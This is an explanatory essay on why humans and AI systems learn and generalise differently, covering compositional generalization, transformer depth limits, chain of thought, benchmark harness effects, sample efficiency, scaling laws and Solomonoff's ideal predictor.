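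The results on SCAN better isolate the effect of training. A transformer got 99.3% of the commands with the new verb wrong after ordinary training, and 0.2% wrong after the new training. On two other tests of new combinations, the error rate fell from 51% and 100% to less than 0.1%. Lake and Baroni changed how the network took in the worked examples for these tests, but still built it from standard transformer parts. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network that learned to recombine colours and animals after training on many related tasks. Like people, it did better when the examples came in blocks instead of mixed together.

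Nearly all of the original failure on the new verb therefore came from the training method. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice, since they are not born able to combine functions as adults do, but acknowledge that no child learns from 100,000 artificial grammars. The experiment shows only that a network can acquire the skill through training, and doesn't establish that people acquire it this way.

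### What the training left out

Lake and Baroni's network still got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures much closer to the task the network had learned. They kept the language from the human experiment and generated 100 new test phrases. The network translated 51 correctly whichever words and colours the phrase used, 24 with only some words and colours, and 25 with none. For one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples raised both figures but did not eliminate the difference between them.

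The training languages included words for repeating a circle two to eight times. The network could not learn a word for repeating it nine times, or even one for leaving it unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rule that repeats a circle four times, it could not reliably learn that rule either, although its training included both shorter and longer repetitions. They did not test people on these items, but it is hard to imagine someone who can learn to repeat a circle eight times but not nine.

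Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni set aside for validation, 179 used a combination of rules that also appeared in training, if one ignores which label stands for which rule. The network did worst on three of these languages, answering only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly.

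These objections show that the training taught a narrower skill than the headline result suggests. The transformer's design may not be at fault, because the training data never contained what the network failed to learn. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that recognise images. Their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on combinations of features that were absent from their training data. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a greater variety of combinations helped.

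Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that even if a network translated every phrase correctly, its score would not explain why it could, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation. That objection matters for a theory of the human mind, but the scores matter more for the question of what a given design can be trained to do.

### The same training in larger networks

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, ran the reverse experiment and gave transformers of seven sizes the same training on 30 million puzzles. Each puzzle shows two boards of 6 by 6 digits. The network has to turn one board into the other through a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block of four digits. The training puzzles were made from random moves.

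The ordinary test used new random puzzles. A harder set, TranSGrid, included series of moves that partly cancel one another, so that few digits change and the boards give little away about how many moves it took. The networks solved these percentages:

| Parameters | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | Hardest third of TranSGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| 11 million | 71.3 | 32.1 | 5.4 |
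| 88 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 15.8 |

With the same training, the larger network scored 8 points higher on the ordinary test and 23 points higher on TranSGrid (second and third rows), so an easy test alone would have understated the benefit of size. The gap between the two tests persisted even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It almost disappeared when Qi and colleagues limited how much the moves interfered with one another, or when they gave the network all the moves except the last.

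The largest of these networks has only 88 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that its 15.8% is the best a network of that size can do. Its answer format may also hold it back, because it writes down only moves and so has to choose the first one without writing out any of the boards in between.

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Each layer can process all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it has only 96 stages in a row before it must produce the next token, however hard the question is.

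Some problems look serial but are not. Suppose that a network has to say whether a string of $n$ zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person might go through the string and switch between "odd" and "even" at every one. A circuit can do it in two stages. In the first, it checks in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to $n$. Let $t_k$ be 1 if there are at least $k$ ones, and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, it computes

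$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \dots \pm t_n$$

With three ones, this is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$, and with four it is 0. The result is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. A longer string needs more units side by side, but no more stages.

Now suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the network has to work out the final order from the list of shuffles. Counting doesn't help, because the same shuffles in a different order can give a different result. The network can still save time by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. But $n$ shuffles take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same.

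William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that some circuit of fixed depth can solve. The circuit may count, as in the example with the ones, and its size may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input. Most experts believe that no such circuit can track five cups through lists of any length, but nobody has proved it.

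The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, so it explains fewer failures than it appears to. If each round of pairing took four layers, a 96-layer network could do 24 rounds, enough for about 16 million shuffles. When a network that deep fails after 20 shuffles, the likely cause is that training did not lead it to the pairing method.

Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeat the process on the remainder. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16, 25. For a very large divisor whose factors are unknown, cryptographers know no method of finding the thousandth result that is much faster than squaring a thousand times in a row. If no such method exists, a network with 96 layers cannot compute that result before producing its next token, however it is trained.

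### Writing out the steps

A language model can get around this limit with a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that it writes out before its answer. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every shuffle. Each token then requires only a look at the previous order and the next shuffle, which takes few layers. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer has up to

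$$L \times (T + 1)$$

stages in a row. With 96 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 96,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can track the cups through any list if the number of steps it writes out grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow as any polynomial of that length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 and also trained small transformers on composing shuffles and on repeated squaring. Shallow networks did badly when they had to answer at once and much better when they had learned to write out the steps.

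The fixed number of steps per token is therefore a limit of the design, but it applies to each token, not to the whole answer. The same network can learn a procedure that gets past it, much as a person can use writing to multiply two four-digit numbers that they could not multiply in their head. The brain has a similar limit, since it has time for about 50 neural steps in half a second.

Writing out more steps also creates more chances for error. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. A longer chain needs either more reliable steps or a way of checking them.

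### Red squares and blue circles

Memory for lists fails mostly because people lose track of which word went where, and vision has a similar problem. A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. A system that simply adds up codes for the features gets the same total in both cases:

$$\text{red} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle}$$

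It also has to record which colour belongs to which shape, a task called binding. People who glimpse several coloured shapes sometimes report the colour of one with the shape of another.

In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues, including Griffiths and Jonathan Cohen, found similar errors in vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. Models such as GPT-4o easily spotted an object whose colour was unique in the picture. When the target shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, the models' accuracy fell as the picture became more crowded. They could count only a few objects reliably, and did better when the objects looked different from one another.

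These models can access a whole picture and thousands of words at once, so a lack of memory does not explain their errors. Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between objects that the model represents with the same codes. Two tasks that share representations interfere with each other in the same way. If Campbell and colleagues are right, part of the human limit comes from how the mind represents things, and more memory would not remove it. But similar errors can have different causes, so the comparison with people is only suggestive.

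Later work indicates that better methods can remove some of the errors. In 2025 Rim Assouel, Campbell and Taylor Webb found that such models tell objects apart by internally labelling their positions, and that binding errors occur when this labelling fails. Amirmohammad Izadi and colleagues drew horizontal lines across pictures and asked GPT-4o to scan each picture row by row. It then searched and counted better, although its weights had not changed. People also make fewer binding errors when they have time to look at objects one by one. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

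### One model, two scores

A model's performance can depend on how its earlier thoughts are passed back to it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. A model plays through a *harness*, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can still see from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses.

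In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of letting them overflow. The widely quoted scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different settings for how much the model reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
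|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, the model scored 45.2 points below perfect in the Standard harness and 0.1 points below perfect in the other harness. Both harnesses used the same network, so its design and weights did not cause the lower score. When the model had access to its earlier reasoning, it did better with no extra reasoning before a move than it did in the Standard harness with the maximum amount.

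The Provider Adapter gave the model access to reasoning that the Standard harness had discarded. It is less clear what to call this difference, but it is more like restoring a memory than teaching a better strategy. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only brief notes would also play badly. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. The Provider Adapter is fairer in this respect for a comparison with people, who remember their plans from one move to the next.

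OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had trained the model to work with its reasoning preserved, so the original harness also tested it in conditions it had not been trained for.

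As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher.

A harness can also change how far training carries over to new tasks. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a language model in a harness that keeps long texts in a file. The model writes short programs that cut the text into pieces and pass each piece to a fresh copy of a model, which receives nothing else. The researchers trained it only on short tasks. In one task, the model had to find two hidden items in up to 64,000 tokens during training, and eight items in up to four million tokens during testing.

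Across six kinds of task, the model in this harness improved almost as much on tasks 2 to 64 times longer than those in training as it did on the short ones. The bare network often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The model's programs for long texts closely resembled its programs for short ones, because cutting a text into pieces works at any length. Training on one subject also helped with others that allowed the same approach. Griffiths expects people to divide problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing a problem helps a network for the related reason that it turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar parts.

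### Design, data and computing power

Researchers have also tried to work out which changes made language models more efficient, meaning that they need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues had estimated that models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a modern transformer and comparing it with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common in 2012.

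In small networks they found a gain of only 7.9 times for all the tested changes together. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the amount of computation. Suppose that each network's avoidable error falls as a power of the computation $C$, with exponent $\alpha$ for the LSTM and a larger exponent $\beta$ for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives an efficiency gain of

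$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - \alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ were 0.8, for example, every hundredfold increase in computation would multiply the gain by 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the budgets of 2023 and arrived at these gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
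| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360, and the shares use logarithms so that they add up. As in the invented table of small and large machines, the value of the better design depends on the size of the budget. Measured progress can therefore continue without new ideas, because the same transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM increases every year as budgets grow.

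The result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and it depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. It is also a factor of 6.5 below the older estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) says the rate of progress may depend on scale but had too little data to test this. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and credit the gains mainly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

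Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may account for some of the missing factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it is plausible that most of the progress comes from data quality, and also plausible that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes that work better at scale.

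The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the largest change in Gundlach's table. Patel and Han also measured answers to fairly easy questions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how well networks predict text. Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less in large models, which have room for low-quality text as well. In their small models, adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains hardly depended on each other.

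## Learning from little data

People appear to have a better method than machines when examples are scarce, even though Go and chess players have learned from machines with better methods. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model reads. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People's sample efficiency could come from evolution or the brain's learning rule, which are both part of the production method. It could also come from the brain's size, which is part of its architecture.

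### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear up to about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words. He compares these figures with the training data of GPT-3 and of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022:

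| | Words so far | GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) | Chinchilla (1 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 83,000 times as much | 170,000 times |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 8,300 times | 17,000 times |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 1,250 times | 2,500 times |

An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so these ratios are about a third too high. The gap has grown since. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, puts it at a minimum of three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes six. Alibaba's Qwen3, released that year, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, six million times the number of words in the first row.

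The ratios compare how much data each learner takes in, not how much it needs to reach the same level of skill. GPT-3 also picked up facts about law and medicine, several languages and some programming. As Frank points out, researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of help. A fairer test is to train a network on about as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

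### What networks learn from 100 million words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. One of its main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares several such studies. The best network scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%. Children process grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

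Networks, then, come fairly close to people on common constructions after learning from a similar number of words, but they do much worse on rarer ones. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that always moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Networks trained on transcripts of talk with children did not reliably follow the correct rule. In another study, networks did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help.

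The latest published results are in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, November 2025). Some networks matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on tests of language understanding. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winning method overall. The organisers also found that networks trained on so little text could not robustly learn a new task from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whereas a schoolchild who has heard far fewer words can learn the rules of a new board game.

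Even these scores overstate how well the networks learn from little data, because the networks are allowed to read the same text ten times, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers argued in an earlier round that people also revisit what they have heard by remembering it. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified comparing this to rereading.

### Whether children get better data

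Children may need fewer words because the words they hear are easier to learn from. Adults speak to them in short sentences about things they can both see. If the wording alone helped, networks should learn more from it too. But GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on Wikipedia. In another study, a mixture of speech and child-oriented text worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent effect. Putting simple sentences before complex ones does not reliably help either.

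Children also see, hear and touch what people talk about. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk fluently, so most of this visual data cannot be essential for language. It may matter more for understanding how objects move.

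In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. It learned to match some common words to pictures, choosing the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. This suggests that a network can learn some word meanings without special inborn knowledge, though this one learned far less than the child did.

A child can also choose what to look at and try things out. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that people combine learning by observation with learning by action, while engineers usually train machines to do each separately. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* describes an experiment in which simulated robots learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta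 dumbbell". Robots that were also rewarded for encountering things that challenged their expectations took about half as long to understand the commands. Such curiosity is useful, but roughly halving the learning time in a small world of coloured shapes explains little of a gap of thousands of times.

### What genes can specify

A newborn gazelle can run within hours of birth, while a robot may need a long period of trial and error to learn to do the same. Griffiths attributes the gazelle's head start to the inductive bias that evolution supplied. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum similarly says that today's AI can start very dumb and become very smart, whereas people are "intelligent from the start".

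Evolution can't pass on knowledge the way an engineer copies a trained network. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the size of the genome with that of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in all. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, which leaves

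$$\frac{6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}} = 0.00006\ \text{bits per synapse}$$

even if the whole genome did nothing but describe the brain. Naming the target of one connection among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, some 600,000 times more than the genome has available. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list of its connections needs roughly 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

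Human genes can therefore specify rules and wiring plans, but not individual connection strengths. A short instruction, such as "connect to nearby cells of this type", can wire billions of neurons if the same pattern repeats across the cortex. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea in artificial networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and built new networks from the compressed description. Some of these performed almost as well as the originals before any further learning.

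The genome's size also limits innate knowledge less than it seems to. In 2019 Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an adult English speaker has learned roughly 12.5 million bits of information about the language, most of it about what words mean. The genome has room for 480 times as much. It could easily contain a strong preference for certain kinds of grammar, though it doesn't contain English itself, since a child learns whichever language other people speak.

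In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths used metalearning to give a network starting weights that favoured the kinds of pattern found in language, without changing its design. The network could then learn artificial languages from a few examples, while one with ordinary starting weights needed far more. The advantage was small on English text from conversations with children. An inductive bias can therefore let a network learn from much less data, but this one did not let it learn a real language from as little data as people need.

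People also acquire inductive biases during their lives. In 2018 Rachit Dubey, Griffiths and colleagues had people play an unfamiliar video game with ladders, keys and spikes. Most finished it in about two minutes. When the researchers changed the pictures so that players could no longer recognise objects or guess what they were for, the game took around 20 minutes. Players could have inherited the tendency to see objects, but they had to learn what a key does. How quickly adults learn is therefore poor evidence of how much of their inductive bias came from evolution.

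### Whether the brain has a better learning rule

Most artificial networks learn by *backpropagation*, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error by tracing the error backwards through the network. Suppose that a signal $x$ passes through two connections of strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, so that the output is $y = w_2 w_1 x$, and the correct output is $t$. To reduce the squared error, the network changes the first connection by an amount proportional to

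$$-(y - t)\, w_2\, x$$

The correct change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A computer can look up that strength, but a neuron has no known way to read the strength of a synapse further along the path. Many neuroscientists therefore doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in this form. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even if fixed random numbers replace $w_2$ in this calculation. But in 2018 Lillicrap and others reported that such methods did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs.

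Geoffrey Hinton, who helped make backpropagation popular in the 1980s, long assumed that the brain's learning rule must be better. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had changed his mind. He estimated that GPT-4 had at most a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might therefore be the better learning algorithm.

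Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, stressed the opposite problem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager, for example, learns to drive with about ten hours of practice. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though their ancestors needed neither. He takes this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning.

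Hinton's figures concern how much knowledge fits into each connection, while Sutskever's cases concern how much skill a learner gains from each example. A learning rule could be good at one and bad at the other. Hinton's comparison also doesn't show that the brain's rule stores knowledge badly. If a lifetime of experience comes to 2 gigabytes, as Zheng and Meister estimate, that is less than 0.0002 bits per synapse. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The brain's figure may be low only because a person never experiences enough to fill the available space.

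Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because a general bias that helps with old skills, such as keeping track of objects, planning and learning from a teacher, could also help with mathematics, even though mathematics is new. Models can also learn quickly after their long training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials, though it did less well in the other direction. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of September 2026, which came after Sutskever's remark, were on games that reward players for working out unfamiliar rules in few moves.

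Better evidence would come from changing the learning rule while keeping the network and data fixed. Yuhang Song, Beren Millidge and colleagues did this in 2024. They describe a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, the bear has an injured ear and can't hear the water, but it still smells the salmon. Backpropagation weakens the connections behind the false expectation of sound. Some of these also support the expectation of salmon, so the bear expects less fish on its next visit. Under an alternative rule, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the connections then change to match it. This preserves the bear's expectation of salmon. In simulations, the alternative rule learned faster than backpropagation in several situations animals face, such as learning from one example at a time. The simulated networks were small, and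 nobody has yet shown that this rule gives a large language model a thousandfold advantage, or that the brain uses it.

### A large brain with a short life

In 2014 Hinton pointed out that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but lives for only about $10^9$ seconds, which leaves 100,000 synapses for each second of experience. Engineers would rarely choose such a ratio. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget can pay for a large network that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. They trained more than 400 networks and fitted a formula for the error:

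$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is the uncertainty in the text that no network can remove. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. For a given amount of compute, the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Frank rounds this to a trillion), did better than an older model four times its size that took about as much compute to train.

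Cannell infers that the human brain is too big for the data of one lifetime. If a synapse corresponds to a parameter, 100 trillion synapses would need $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, which is 5 million times the number of words that Frank's keen reader has taken in. The gap is much smaller if we count data from all the senses. Cannell's estimate of $10^{15}$ bits in a lifetime would make about $6 \times 10^{13}$ tokens at 16 bits each, about a thirtieth of what would be needed. Cannell adds that whales and elephants have more room for a large brain, but that their neuron counts levelled off at a similar order of magnitude.

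The numbers in this inference are uncertain. DeepMind measured transformers that read text once, and nobody knows how to convert synapses into parameters or a day of seeing into tokens. "Too big" also means only that an engineer with the same computing budget would have trained a smaller network on more data. A person can't choose to get more data, and with a fixed amount of data the formula always predicts that a larger network will do better.

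The formula also limits how much size can help. Chinchilla's second and third terms are 0.083 and 0.163, or about 0.247 together. An infinitely large network would have no second term, so it could reach the same error with a third term of 0.247, which would take 320 billion tokens. Infinite size would therefore cut the data needed by a factor of only 4.4. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, which give a factor of about 7. With either set of constants, size accounts for very little of the gap between models and children, provided that the networks learn in the usual way.

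Researchers have since looked for better ways to use plentiful computation when data is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on 200 million tokens, less than Frank's keen reader has read and heard. Repeating the text or enlarging the network eventually made results worse, because the networks fitted accidental patterns in the training text. Penalising large weights 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this. The researchers then averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimate that, with unlimited computation, these changes together would match the standard method trained on 5.2 times as much data. A single network an eighth of the combined size could be trained to keep most of the improvement from averaging.

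In early 2026 the research group Q Labs ran an open contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, which gave entrants 100 million tokens and almost no limit on computation. After a few weeks Q Labs reported that a group of large networks had matched a standard network trained on about ten times as much text. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, keep improving over many more repetitions of the same text than ordinary models. A diffusion model also won a prize in the third BabyLM round, though it scored below the previous year's winning method. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computation and scores in the two text-only tracks, where entrants could train a network on its text at most ten times.

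These experiments suggest that larger networks and more computation can make up for having five to ten times less data. The experiments also changed the training method, so even this gain cannot be attributed to size alone. Networks as large as the brain might show a further gain, but nobody has trained one on only as many words as a child encounters.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can buy it with enough data or build it in by hand. Leaving out some details, his definition is

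$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

where the difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the learner already knows or has practised. Chollet measures all of these quantities with the theory of information, which makes the definition precise but very hard to apply.

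Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child and a network reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. The child starts with 90 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of experience, while the network starts with 10 and needs 990. The network needs 99 times as much experience, but the child is only ten times as intelligent by Chollet's definition, because knowledge and experience add up to 100 units for the child and 1,000 for the network. The score therefore depends on why people learn efficiently. Chollet's formula lowers it for knowledge that evolution supplied, but not for a larger brain. Nor would it lower the score for a good learning rule, unless one counts the rule itself as prior knowledge.

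Chollet designed his tests to keep prior knowledge equal by relying only on what nearly everyone knows early in life, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what symmetry looks like. This makes people and machines easier to compare, but it doesn't show how efficient a learner could be.

### The best possible learner

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. Universal AI builds on this predictor and also chooses actions, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

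Solomonoff proved that the predictor learns with very few errors. If the observations are a sequence of zeros and ones, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability that the next symbol is a one, given the symbols so far, and $M_t$ is the predictor's estimate of that probability. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the sequences that the environment $\mu$ might produce. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The sum is finite even though it covers the entire future. A fair coin adds no error once the predictor says 50%, because the sum counts only the gap between the predicted and true probabilities.

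The proof starts from the shortest correct program, which has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The predictor therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of its true probability, so its total surprise exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most $K(\mu)$ bits. An error of size $e$ adds at least $2e^2/\ln 2$ bits of surprise on average, and dividing $K(\mu)$ by $2/\ln 2$ gives the bound on the sum of squared errors. For an environment of 100 bits, that sum is at most 34.7, so the predictor can be wrong by 0.5 at most about 138 times on average.

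For language, the bound suggests that a child encounters more than enough words to learn from. If English has a complexity of 12.5 million bits, the ideal predictor's extra surprise over 60 million words averages at most 0.2 bits per word, compared with the roughly 5 bits a word carries at the typist's rate of 1 bit per character. So the problem itself doesn't seem to require trillions of words. But Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits covers only what speakers know about English. Predicting what people will say next also takes knowledge of the world, whose complexity nobody has measured.

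No machine can run this predictor. Assigning the weights requires determining which programs produce the observations so far, and some programs run forever without producing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it has no way to calculate how much error remains. There are also about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits each, too many to run them all. Any real learner, whether a brain or a chip, therefore has to rely on shortcuts.

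The bound also doesn't show how close people come to the ideal. Nobody can compute the complexity of a child's surroundings, and that complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Changing the language adds or removes a fixed number of bits, which matters little over an endless sequence but could matter a lot over one childhood. A good inductive bias in effect gives a learner a language in which its world has a short description. The genome could hold up to 6 billion bits of this bias, so a person might make fewer errors than a predictor that started without it.

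The comparison requires a person's total prediction error over a lifetime, but researchers have only test scores. The bound is also an upper limit, so the ideal predictor may do much better in a particular environment. Chollet believes people are already near the best possible efficiency, but a child who needs a thousandth of a model's data might still need a thousand times as much as an ideal learner with the same inherited bias.

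## What each answer predicts about the ceiling of artificial systems

Nobody can build Solomonoff's ideal predictor, so how far real machines go will depend on which human limits they share. Memory, speed, learning and inherited knowledge each seem to hold people back on some tasks, and each leads to a different prediction about machines:

| Source of the human limit | Prediction for machines |
|---|---|
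| The brain's size, speed or memory | Machines with better hardware pass people, even if their methods are no better |
| The learning rule | Machines pass people only if their rule is better |
| Knowledge inherited from other people | Machines that copy people stall near human level, unless they produce new data |
| The problem itself | Machines do the same work faster and in more copies, but their answers are hardly better |

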